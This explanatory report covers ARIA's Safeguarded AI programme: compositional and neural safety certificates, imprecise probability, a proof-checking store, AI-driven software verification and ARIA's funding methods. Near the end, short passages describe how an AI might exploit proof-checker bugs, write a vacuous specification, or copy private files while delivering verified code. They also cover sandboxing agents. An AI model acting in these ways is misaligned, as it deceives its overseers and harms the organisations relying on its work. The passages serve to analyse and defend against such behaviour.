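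The pharmacy's backup, for example, assumes that an emergency order arrives within five steps. The warehouse can guarantee this on the assumption that the pharmacy never has more than one emergency order outstanding, which the pharmacy guarantees.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, treat each part as a machine with an internal state, an input and an output. Certifying a machine means proving two statements:

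1. If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is also safe.
2. If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring between the machines also needs a certificate. The machines' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply every machine's assumption and the intended guarantee for the whole system. The paper proves that certified machines joined by certified wiring form a certified system.

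The argument works even though the pharmacy and the warehouse rely on each other, because each machine's output depends only on its current state. If both start in safe states, both outputs meet their guarantees, so both inputs meet their assumptions, and both machines are safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

A second rule covers simplified models. Suppose one model of the pharmacy tracks every box and its expiry date, and another only counts the boxes. If every step of the detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the simple one, a certificate for the simple model also covers the detailed one. Capucci and Myers use "double" categories because they have one direction for wiring systems together and another for relating a system to a simpler version of itself. The general theory comes from *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025).

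The paper's title refers to systems that change continuously. A Lyapunov function measures how far such a system is from its resting state. If the function always falls, the system returns to rest. A Lyapunov function is similar to a barrier certificate, but it has to fall with certainty, whereas a barrier certificate only has to avoid rising on average. If something outside the system disturbs it, the Lyapunov function has to fall only when it is large compared with the disturbance.

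Suppose an upper water tank drains into a lower one. Let x and y be how many litres the upper and lower tanks hold above their normal levels, and let a be the extra flow into the upper tank, in litres per hour. Each tank loses extra water at an hourly rate equal to its excess, so x changes at the rate a − x and y at the rate x − y.

The square of the excess works as a Lyapunov function for each tank:

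- x² changes at the rate 2x(a − x), which is never more than a² − x².
- y² changes at the rate 2y(x − y), which is never more than x² − y².

For both tanks together, we can count the upper tank twice and use W = 2x² + y². The limits then add up to 2a² − x² − y², which is never more than 2a² − W/2. The simpler sum x² + y² is not enough, because the x² terms cancel and leave a limit of a² − y², which does not show that the sum falls when all the excess water is in the upper tank.

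With no extra inflow, W therefore falls at a rate of at least half its value per hour, and both tanks return to normal. If the extra inflow stays within 1 litre per hour in either direction and both tanks start at normal, W never exceeds 4, so the lower tank stays within 2 litres of normal. Because the calculation used only the two limits, an engineer could replace the lower tank with a different one that obeys the same limit, and the certificate for the whole system would still hold. ARIA wanted the language to support small, local changes like this.

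Capucci and Myers's general condition for joining two systems in sequence is that there is "enough slack", meaning that the first system's function falls fast enough to offset what that system passes on to the second. The sum x² + y² has no slack, but doubling the upper tank's term creates some.

The joint certificate is correct, but its limit is looser than necessary. The lower tank stays within 1 litre of normal, half the proven limit, and the gap widens as more tanks are added. For ten tanks in a row, the best weights guarantee only that the last tank stays within about 5 litres of normal, although the true limit is still 1. The simpler yes-or-no rule gives the exact limit here, because an inflow within 1 of normal keeps the upper tank within 1, which in turn keeps the lower tank within 1. However, that rule does not show that the tanks recover after a disturbance.

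Capucci and Myers both hold ARIA grants, and ARIA's 2026 thesis lists their paper among its further reading. The paper contains proofs but no software or tests on a real system, and it leaves practical implementation to future work. Engineers already knew that stable systems can be joined in sequence, a result the paper takes from the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. The paper adds a common form for this rule and the rule about machines that move in steps. But the continuous case did not fit the general method, so Capucci and Myers had to construct it separately.

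### Uncertainty that no single probability captures

The pharmacists' first certificate relied on one exact probability of a rise in stock. In its call, ARIA asked for a stronger guarantee that holds for every model in a class, because people often cannot justify one exact set of probabilities.

A standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also choose red over blue. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because red has probability 1/3 and green and blue share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is no less likely than red. The alternative is to keep every distribution that fits the known facts, with the probability of green anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The set of these distributions is called a credal set. The call suggested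 credal sets as a starting point for combining ordinary randomness with this kind of ignorance.

Now suppose the pharmacists know only that the probability of a rise, p, lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The cautious certificate for a probability of at least 0.55, V(k) = (9/11)ᵏ, also covers this range. Its expected value after one step is V(k) multiplied by

p × 9/11 + (1 − p) × 11/9

For p = 0.55 this comes to 0.45 + 0.55, which is exactly 1. For p = 0.65 it is about 0.96. The expression is linear in p, so its value for any p in between lies between these two results, and the checker had to test only the two ends of the range. V therefore never rises on average, and the limit for 20 units is still about 1.8%.

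The guarantee holds even if p changes within the range. It could be 0.65 in summer and 0.55 in winter. It could even drop whenever the shelf is nearly empty, perhaps because neighbouring hospitals run short at the same time. The condition holds at every step for every p in the range, so the limit still holds.

A single estimate would hide most of this. If p is 0.65 throughout, the risk is only about 1 in 240,000. At the midpoint, 0.6, it is 0.03%. If the pharmacists averaged the risk over the range, treating every fixed value as equally likely, they would get about 0.2%, roughly an eighth of the worst case of 1.8%. Someone who has to meet a strict limit needs the worst-case figure.

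Certificates are one way to handle credal sets. Another is the small programming language in Liell-Cock and Staton's *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (2026). A user can write ordinary random choices alongside choices whose probability is unknown or known only within a range. In one example, a robot has to make two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program tries both ends of the range for each move and gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that the robot reaches its goal.

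The answer can be exact even when some inputs are unknown. In the Monty Hall game, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with a goat behind it, and the contestant may switch. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the other two, and nobody knows which the host prefers. The program still gives a probability of exactly 2/3 that switching wins.

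An average can depend on whether two unknown probabilities are the same. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you stand to win or lose £10, and then a coin of unknown bias decides whether the bet is called off. If the same unknown coin is used for wins and losses, the average result is zero whatever its bias. If one unknown coin is used for wins and another for losses, the average could be anything from −£5 to £5. In Liell-Cock and Staton's language, every unknown has a name, and unknowns with the same name have the same probability.

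The names also solve a problem with the order of steps. If a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias are tossed, and the bias is fixed beforehand, the probability that they match is exactly 50%. But when the fair coin is tossed first, the usual mathematics of credal sets lets the unknown bias depend on how it landed, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, even though the order of two unrelated steps should not matter. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) supplied the theory for a remedy, and Liell-Cock and Staton turned it into a language whose compiler rejects programs that reuse a name by accident. Someone worried about an opponent may want the wider range, since the opponent could react to the first coin. The pharmacy certificate allows for such reactions.

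To give exact answers, the program has to try 2ᵏ combinations for k unknowns, which limits how many unknowns it can handle. The largest timing test, an urn with 15 colours, had 13 unknowns and 8,192 combinations. A faster method gives bounds that are always correct but may be too wide, because it does not track which unknowns are shared. For the bet with one unknown coin, it returns −£5 to £5 instead of zero. The language handles only models with finitely many outcomes. It is a prototype of about 1,200 lines. ARIA was one of four funders of the work.

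A program that gave the pharmacy a separate unknown at each of 100 steps would have to work through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to get an exact answer. The certificate required only two checks and covered an unlimited period, but someone had to find the certificate before it could be checked.

### Certificates trained as neural networks

A person can use a little algebra to find a certificate for a random walk, but a complicated system may have no simple formula for one. In that case, researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate and then prove that it is valid.

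Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, did this for digital circuits. In one example, a buffer fills with seven packets, empties, and fills again. The specification requires it to become full again and again, forever. A suitable certificate, V, counts down the steps until the buffer is next full, starting no higher than 14. If the buffer could stop filling for good, V would have to fall by at least one at every step forever. But V is a whole number that never drops below zero, so it can't keep falling, and the buffer must always become full again.

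The method has four steps:

1. Run the circuit from random starting states and record what happens.
2. Train a small neural network whose output falls whenever the rule requires it to, in all the recorded steps.
3. Convert the network's parameters to whole numbers.
4. Ask a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, for any possible step of the circuit that breaks the rule.

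If the solver finds such a step, the researchers add it to the data and retrain the network. If it proves that none exists, the circuit meets the specification. The third step also deals with the objection that computers round the results of arithmetic, because the solver checks the same whole-number arithmetic that the certificate uses.

The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues tested them on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten standard circuit designs. Each tool had up to five hours per task. The neural method completed 180, a leading commercial tool completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57 respectively.

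The neural method's advantage over the commercial tool came entirely from three designs, on which it completed all 95 tasks and the commercial tool completed 59. On the other seven designs, the commercial tool completed 97 of 99 tasks and the neural method 85. The neural method failed on all ten tasks for a video display circuit because training got stuck before the network satisfied even the recorded examples. On a serial transmitter, the older tools took less than a second and the neural method took a few minutes. These results are good evidence that trained certificates can extend the range of circuits that engineers can verify, but weaker evidence that they should replace existing tools.

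Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed retraining after the solver found a mistake. Checking the certificate took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, although people often describe certificates as hard to find and easy to check. Checking a certificate is still easier than verifying the circuit without one.

The paper credits ARIA with part of its funding. Much of the research was probably under way before the theory strand began, since the paper appeared only a few months later, in October 2024.

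Circuits like these involve no probabilities. Giacobbe, Abate and Diptarko Roy extended certificates to random systems with more complicated specifications, of the kind written in temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) includes the example of a gambler who starts with £50 and wins each £1 bet with probability 0.51. The problem is to determine how likely it is that the gambler's money eventually stays at £100 or more without ever having fallen below £10.

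Their certificate has two parts. The first shows that the chance of ever dropping to £9 is at most (49/51)⁴¹, or about 19%. The second shows that if this never happens, the gambler is certain to end up permanently above £100. The chance of success is therefore at least 80%, and a matching certificate for failure shows that it is at most 81%. This certificate also establishes that a good outcome is likely to happen eventually, whereas the barrier certificate for the pharmacy could establish only that a bad outcome was unlikely ever to happen.

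The prototype software searches for certificates among polynomials instead of training neural networks. It worked on several small examples with infinitely many states, but the search needs far more computation as the polynomials grow. A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), from a separate group, also announced the first certificate of this general type, so progress here evidently did not depend on ARIA's project leaders alone.

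Two papers from May 2026 extend this work. Even when a system meets its specification, a search for a certificate can fail because none exists. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) rules this out for a large class of random systems, though it does not make certificates easier to find. If the specification holds with certainty, a certificate always exists. Otherwise, there is a certificate for a probability arbitrarily close to the true one.

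Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, suggest a way to find such a certificate. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns which actions lead to reward, and a "value function" estimates the future reward from each state, giving later rewards less weight. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at its goal, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Before the robot arrives, the value of its current state is 0.9 times the expected value of the next, so the value rises by a ninth per step on average. The highest possible value is 10, and 10 minus the current value falls on average until the robot reaches the goal, as the certificate requires. The ordinary training of a controller could therefore produce its certificate as a by-product.

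The theorem covers systems with infinitely many states, but the experiments used a small grid, where the researchers calculated the values exactly instead of learning them. The theorem also requires a controller that succeeds with probability 1, so it would not apply to the pharmacy's controller, which has a 0.03% risk of running out.

Checking trained certificates is also becoming a standard task outside ARIA's programme. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that gives competing programs a neural certificate, the controller and a description of how the system moves. The programs must prove that, throughout a bounded region, every state the certificate approves is safe and the system never leaves the approved states.

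### The common language and the case for category theory

The theory strand's clearest measured success, on digital circuits, used no category theory, and the calculation for the two tanks did not need any. It is therefore unclear whether category theory achieves anything here that simpler tools could not, or only restates known results more abstractly.

A parallel line of research gives some support to the doubt. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) prove that, in any setting that satisfies a short list of axioms, a system is stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function. This single proof covers both systems that move in steps and systems that change continuously. But the sequel, *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025), states that many natural notions from the classical theory cannot be expressed with such minimal axioms. An engineer who needs one of those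 notions has to add assumptions, each of which may narrow the range of systems the theory covers.

Ammann defends the approach by arguing that different kinds of model, such as programs, electronic circuits and Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places), all consist of objects connected according to rules. A single foundation could therefore represent them all and let people combine them, though Ammann calls this a "bet". Capucci and Myers similarly argue that once they have proved the rules for wiring and simplifying in general, a user can switch to a different kind of system without proving them again.

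Liell-Cock and Staton's language is the better evidence, because there the abstract theory led directly to working software. In the usual mathematics of credal sets, swapping unrelated steps can change the answer. They used category theory to describe this fault exactly and to find a repair that a compiler can enforce. Someone could explain the fault with two coins and no category theory, but designing a language that avoids it in every program is harder.

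Simpler tools will often be enough for a single system. Category theory would be useful for letting engineers reuse proofs across many kinds of model, which requires a common language for describing those models.

In May 2026, Ammann still described the reference definition as something the programme aimed to deliver, along with a library of results about combining models. The stated aim is to cover continuous and discrete systems, random and non-random behaviour, and both ordinary probability and the kind of ignorance in Ellsberg's urn. The published work covers parts of this in separate notations. Liell-Cock and Staton's programs are written in an extension of the language Haskell and describe finite random choices. Giacobbe and colleagues' tool reads circuit designs in an industry format. Capucci and Myers's rules have not been implemented in software.

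The lines of work may meet. Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe and Roy for discussions, and plan to extend their rules for joining systems so that they cover supermartingale certificates. If they succeed, engineers could separately certify a warehouse and a pharmacy, each with its own random events, and combine the results into a limit on the risk for both.

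## From theory to software: the platform, the first applications and the cybersecurity projects

Engineers can use the theorists' language only once software can read it, store it and check proofs in it. ARIA pays for that software through the platform strand. Teams in Technical Area 1.2 build the store and the proof checkers, and teams in Technical Area 1.3 build the interfaces for using them.

### A store that checks what goes into it

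Programmers keep code in version-control systems such as Git, which record every change and merge the work of many people. Git compares lines of text without regard to their meaning. When ARIA advertised for builders in February 2025, it wanted a store for structured mathematical objects instead: world models, specifications and the proofs that connect them. In the design ARIA set out in May 2026, a change enters the store only if it comes with a valid proof.

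Suppose the store holds the pharmacists' model, in which the stock rises with probability 0.6, their 0.1% limit on the chance of running out, and the certificate (2/3)ᵏ for a starting stock of 20 units. New delivery records suggest that the probability is closer to 0.55, so an AI agent edits the model. The checker repeats its calculation, 0.55 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 3/2, and gets about 1.04. The certificate now rises on average, so it is no longer valid. The agent can replace it with (9/11)ᵏ, but for 20 units this only guarantees that the chance of running out is at most about 1.8%, which is above the pharmacists' limit. To get the edit accepted, the agent must also propose a larger starting stock, and 35 units are enough.

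Such a rule would cause trouble if it applied to everything. If the store rejected the corrected figure until somebody found room for 15 more units, the pharmacists would keep relying on a model they knew to be wrong. It would be safer to accept corrections to a model immediately and mark every proof that used the old figure as out of date. The strict rule makes more sense for controllers.

Checking on entry is most useful when many agents work in parallel. Suppose the pharmacy's backup places an emergency order when stock falls to ten units, the delivery arrives within five steps, and the stock falls by at most one unit per step. One agent lowers the ordering point to seven to save shelf space, which still leaves at least two units when the delivery arrives. Another agent switches to a cheaper supplier that delivers within eight steps, which also leaves at least two units if the order is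 placed at ten. Both agents' proofs are correct, but the pharmacy might run out before the delivery arrives if both edits are made. Git could merge them without reporting a conflict, because they change different lines. A store that checks the combined version would reject whichever edit came second. The agents would not have to trust or even know about each other, provided that every assumption they relied on was in the store.

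ARIA wanted the platform to check several kinds of proof, including Lean proofs, the output of automatic solvers, and barrier certificates in the form of neural networks. This makes the platform useful to more people, but users have to trust several checkers, and a mistake in any of them could lead the platform to accept a false proof. ARIA also considered having the platform turn a verified neural controller into a program that computes exactly the function in the proof, which would eliminate discrepancies caused by rounding.

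AI agents write proofs faster than people can read them, but a sound checker can verify the proofs, so people only have to read the specification. The interfaces are therefore meant to help experts write a specification, and to show them sample runs of the model and any counterexample that exposes a gap. For example, a simulated controller might keep a pharmacy's shelf full by never dispensing anything. A pharmacist would notice the missing requirement much sooner by watching the simulation than by reading formulas. ARIA planned to judge these interfaces by reviews from the programme's own teams, who are unusually comfortable with mathematics, so good reviews would be weak evidence that a pharmacist could use them.

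The platform call was for three to six teams, mainly from software companies and similar organisations, to start in June 2025. Work on the store was to last 27 months and work on the interfaces 30, with a decision after the first year on whether each team should continue. The store's builders were to spend that year agreeing requirements with the theorists, but the theorists' reference definition was still unfinished in May 2026, so the requirements could still change. ARIA had also planned to train specialised AI to work with the platform, but dropped this plan because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The platform now has to suit agents that ARIA does not train and that change every few months.

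ARIA's page of funded projects lists the leaders of the 22 theory projects but not the builders of the platform. ARIA still says it is "building and testing" the toolkit. Its terms require the builders to release their software under the permissive MIT and Apache 2 licences so that anyone can reuse it. The requirement also had a political purpose, because ARIA hoped the platform might eventually let several countries or companies verify claims that an AI system complies with international rules, and none of them would accept a checker they could not inspect.

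A checker can establish that a risk is below 0.1%, but not that 0.1% is the right limit. If the pharmacists know only that the probability of a rise is at least 0.55, a limit of 0.1% requires 35 units and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 46. The hospital pays for the extra eleven units, some of which may expire on the shelf, while patients suffer if the medicine runs out. ARIA opened a separate call, Technical Area 1.4, for researchers in economics, law, politics and the social sciences to study how the people affected could decide such limits together. The software must then use the limits they agree on. The store's permission system will determine who can change a limit, and public deliberation will achieve little if the engineers who run the system can change it alone.

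### The first applications

ARIA originally wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI in a safer form than a chatbot. A grid operator, for instance, would receive a controller with a proven limit on the risk of a blackout, and would never have direct access to the AI that designed it. The call suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible fields. Nine teams were to do the preparatory work. The University of Oxford led two of them, including one on AI for business processes.

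ARIA's featured example is SAILS, a team that worked on the supply of medicines, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test some of them.

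Eighty interviews at the start of a mathematical project can greatly change the probabilities it calculates. For example, a manufacturer might need one good batch of a drug each month and make two in case one fails. If each batch fails with probability 5%, independently of the other, both fail with probability 0.25%. But a buyer might mention in an interview that both batches use an ingredient from the same factory, and that in 1% of months the ingredient is contaminated and ruins both. The chance of having no good batch then rises to about 1.25%, five times as high. Someone who orders the ingredient every month would know about the shared factory, which a proof checker would not detect.

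A guarantee starts from models and interviews, and ARIA does not report that SAILS has proved a limit on the risk of a shortage in a working supply chain. A planned second phase was meant to build products with such guarantees, but ARIA cancelled it when it turned to cybersecurity. ARIA let all nine first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The teams were preparing to test the programme's original claim, that a gatekeeper can run something physical and valuable under a proven limit, but because of the cancellation that test has not taken place.

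### What verification used to cost

Cybersecurity is an easier place to begin because the thing to verify is a program. A program follows exact rules, so a model of it can be nearly complete, whereas a model of a supply chain has to include factories, weather and people.

Even so, few people had the resources to verify one. The seL4 team spent 27 person-years on 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that might take an engineer between two and 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take about 46 person-years. Proof effort has also tended to grow faster than program size, which made larger systems even harder to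 verify.

The best evidence that the expense could be worthwhile came from HACMS, a programme run by the American agency DARPA. Its engineers used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the vehicles withstood intense attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was lead author of the 2017 account of the programme. HACMS showed that proofs could protect a few important machines when specialists had years to work on them, but left open whether anyone could do the same for ordinary software.

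ARIA argued in its cybersecurity call of May 2026 that AI had changed this. It cited *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write a program and prove it correct from a formal specification alone. Across 12,504 specifications, the models succeeded on 82% of those in the language Dafny, 44% of those in Verus (for Rust programs) and 27% of those in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of it spelled out, which probably explains part of the difference. The figures are now mainly of historical interest.

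ARIA also argues in the call that attackers have an advantage over defenders because of how people currently write software. A defender normally has to secure every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one that works. An attack through code depends on the code doing something its designers did not intend. If the designers can state everything the code may do, and prove that it does nothing else, then in ARIA's words "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

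This is true only for attacks that work purely through code. ARIA estimates that such attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost. A proof about one layer of a computer also does not protect the layers underneath. A compiler can introduce a fault into a program whose source code is correct, and a processor can have faults of its own. ARIA wants its teams to extend their proofs over time from source code to compiled code and eventually to the design of the chip. The lower levels often lack a description precise enough to prove anything about. Manufacturers typically define a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and some ambiguities become apparent only when two chips behave differently.

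### Eight weeks to build, test and choose again

The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a published specification. Independent testers, who can watch the work throughout, then spend a week trying to break it. They report every attempt, with enough detail to reproduce any that succeed. In the eighth week, the team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

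The first teams were due to start in September 2026 and the programme ends in November 2027, which leaves time for about seven cycles. ARIA chose short cycles because it could not predict what AI would be able to prove a year later. A team with a fixed two-year plan might end up proving something that had become easy. ARIA expected each team to have only two to four people but allowed an average of up to £200,000 of computing per cycle, so it evidently expects AI to do much of the work.

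One of ARIA's example targets is a control program for private networks that use WireGuard, a system for encrypting traffic between devices. The control program decides which devices can find and reach which others, and it has to handle new devices, new keys, policy changes and device removals. A team might try to prove that a device's settings list another device only if both are approved and the policy allows them to connect.

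The proof would resemble the one for compressed files. Before any device has joined, there are no settings, so the statement is true. For each kind of event, the team then assumes the statement was true before the event and proves it is still true afterwards. Suppose the code for removing a laptop cancels the laptop's approval and wipes its settings, but leaves it on everyone else's lists. The proof fails at that step, and the team finds the mistake before anyone uses the program.

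Even after the team corrects the code, a server that is offline when the laptop is removed keeps its old list until it reconnects, and until then the statement is false whatever the control program does. The team could weaken the statement to cover only devices that have been online since the removal. Or it could make every list expire after an hour and prove that no device uses an older one, but a server that lost its connection for longer than that would then be cut off from everything. Both versions can be proved, and a hospital and a bank might reasonably choose differently. A buyer told only that the product was "formally verified" would not know which version it had.

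A second example is SSH, the system administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. ARIA's minimum target is a verified version of the part that handles messages before a user logs in, and its most ambitious is a complete SSH server that could replace existing ones. ARIA favours staged targets like this because a team that gets only halfway still has something useful. It also favours components that operators can add to old systems without rebuilding them, because power stations and hospitals can rarely shut down for an upgrade.

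ARIA announced eight projects in October 2026, in *Can AI help us prove software is secure?*, although its call had envisaged only three to six building teams and one team of testers. The projects deal with both software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents, so that an agent cannot reach anything outside its permitted area, to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. In the call, ARIA had said it was especially interested in four sorts of target:

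- components that protect critical infrastructure, such as programs that control remote access;
- software on which many other programs depend, such as operating systems, browsers and compilers;
- the systems that run AI models, where a fault could expose users' conversations or let someone steal the model;
- proof checkers themselves.

Proof checkers are on the list because AI creates a new risk that their bugs will be exploited. A mathematician who found a bug in a checker would probably report it, but an AI system searching millions of possible proofs for one that passes may find the bug and use it without intending to deceive. The checker would then certify a false statement.

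The list of projects may grow, because ARIA has kept the call open and reviews new proposals every quarter. Results will take longer, since ARIA scheduled the first interim milestone after three cycles, which would be mid-February 2027 for a team that started on time.

The week of testing is the most informative part of the design, because the testers look for problems that a proof doesn't cover. If they break a component without finding a fault in the checker, either the specification left something out or one of the assumptions was false, and the team learns which. The team learns less if the testers don't break the component, especially if they are busy. ARIA expected them to handle three to five teams at once. With seven or eight, each component might get less attention unless ARIA hired more testers or staggered the cycles.

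ARIA will also judge projects by whether anyone adopts the results. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they keep ownership of the software. If a team has not moved towards using or selling its work within a year of finishing, ARIA can require it to license the work to others or release it. Specifications and proofs alone may not satisfy a cautious customer, who would also want to run the checker on the exact program being sold.

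### What AI can prove now

When ARIA published the call, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asked whether the technology was ready for an effort on the scale of Y2K, the worldwide repair of computers' date handling before 2000. Part of the answer has become clear in the months since.

One obstacle is deciding what to prove. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem states. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody has an equally authoritative statement of what a web browser should do.

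Anthropic avoided this difficulty when it worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests whether programs crash when given vast numbers of generated inputs. The researchers turned these tests into theorems. They did not have to work out what each library was for, because a requirement not to crash applies to nearly all of them.

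Each theorem concerns one of 239 entry points, the places where a test passes its input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem states that the program will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so it would be impossible to test them all.

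The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point, and the total is 1,800 times the length of CompCert. Lines in different proof languages are not strictly comparable, and a proof about compiled code involves far more small steps than a proof about the original program. But no team of people could have written or read this much, so anyone who accepts the result is relying on the proof checker and the statements of the theorems.

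Those statements are fairly narrow. A library that returned a wrong answer every time could still satisfy them. They also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, within a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they would run a different compiled version that the theorems do not cover. But many dangerous faults are memory errors, so ruling them out for a commonly used library is valuable even if nothing else about the library is known.

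Private companies are now doing some similar work without ARIA's money. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is writing an exact description in Lean of the low-level language that Nvidia's chips use, so that people can prove things about the programs that run AI models. ARIA had complained that this kind of groundwork was missing.

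Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction*, arguing that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. He has been right so far about the cost of proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more guarded, and concludes that better AI could remove many but not all of the practical barriers to verifying critical software.

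People in the business mostly agree that the remaining barrier is specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short instructions led to 16 fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this but think it does not show that the package is correct, because the AI proved things about its own description of the code, which may differ from the code itself. They conclude that the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company has an interest in this being true because it sells that kind of judgement, but the work on the 123 libraries, where AI wrote 180 million lines of proof for a requirement that fits in one sentence, supports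 the same conclusion.

### What a proof shows about the AI that wrote the code

A checked proof about a program holds even if the AI that wrote the program was careless or malicious. For the same reason, the proof is hardly any evidence about the AI's aims. A system with harmful aims could write a correct file compressor because doing so would not interfere with those aims, and it would have good reason to do so if it knew its work would be checked. A hundred correct programs show that the AI is competent at programming, but they are very little evidence of how it would behave on a task that nobody checks. The proof also does not cover what the AI did while writing the program. An agent with access to a company's computers could copy private files and still deliver a verified component.

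The guarantee is weakest when the same AI writes both the program and the specification. Suppose the specification for the private network is "no removed device can connect", and the AI defines a removed device by a test that no device can ever pass. Every possible program then meets the specification, including one that lets every device connect. People can catch this without reading the proof, by removing a device in a trial run and checking whether it meets the definition. They can also break the program on purpose and see whether the AI can still prove that it meets the specification. If it can, the specification is too weak. These checks take minutes and work equally well whether the flaw was deliberate or accidental.

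ARIA's project on containing AI agents makes more direct use of verified code for AI safety. A proof that an agent cannot open a file or network connection outside its permitted area remains valid however capable the agent is, as long as the hardware and other assumptions hold. But an agent is useful only if some of its work leaves that area. The proof can cover the route the work takes, but a person who receives a plan or advice from the agent still has to decide whether to act on it.

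## How ARIA allocates, redirects and stops funding

ARIA could switch from supply chains to secure software partway through the programme because Parliament had set the agency up to take risks. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ARIA may give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure, so a failed project does not by itself show that ARIA has misused public money. The encyclopaedia article *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* gives the agency's legal mandate as ten years and its first budget as about £800 million over five years. The £59 million for Safeguarded AI was about 7% of that budget.

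Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to ask most public bodies for their records. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small agency. ARIA still publishes a lot, including its theses and calls for proposals, but it decides what to publish. The Act can't be used by unsuccessful applicants to obtain reviewers' comments or by journalists to find out how much each team received.

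### A director instead of a panel

A conventional research funder sends each proposal to academics in the same field, and a panel then ranks the proposals largely on their scores. If three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 and another 8, 8 and 8, the second has the higher average, even though two of the three preferred the first. Averaging therefore favours ideas that every expert finds fairly good over ideas that divide them. Safeguarded AI would probably have struggled under this system, since by Dalrymple's account few people thought its aim was practical.

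An ARIA director writes a thesis, then invites proposals that would advance it. In the April 2024 theory call, ARIA told applicants it expected proposals to "spike", meaning to be strong on some criteria and weak on others. Applicants had to explain how their project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money. Experts from inside and outside the agency reviewed the proposals, but only as advisers. The director recommended a set of projects that would work well together and had to justify the choices within ARIA.

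ARIA ran the call quickly, opening it on 11 April and planning to tell applicants the result 90 days later, on 10 July. Theorists could start work without first persuading a sceptical panel that guarantees were possible.

Dalrymple wrote the thesis, chose the researchers and judged whether the approach was working. Directors and reviewers did, though, have to withdraw from any decision in which they had a conflict of interest, and Dalrymple published his thesis for comment before asking for proposals. In response to the comments, he moved the first applications call from last in the sequence to second, so that future users could influence the tools earlier. But readers could only comment, and a researcher who thought the whole approach mistaken had little reason to apply.

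ARIA wanted the theorists it chose to change problems if their first choice turned out to be wrong or too hard. It planned to survey all of them confidentially twice a year about one another's work, in order to approximate each project's "Shapley value". This measure from game theory is the amount a participant adds to a joint result on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined.

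Suppose a modelling language is worth 2 on its own, a proof checker is worth nothing on its own, and the two together are worth 10. If the language comes first, it adds 2 and the checker adds 8. If the checker comes first, it adds nothing and the language adds 10. The Shapley value averages each one's contribution over the two orders, giving 6 for the language and 4 for the checker. The checker gets credit for making another team's work more useful, which suits a programme that wants a single common language. A theorist whose results no other team can use would score poorly, however good the results, although ARIA also planned to ask about interest from outside the programme.

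### Who has run the programme

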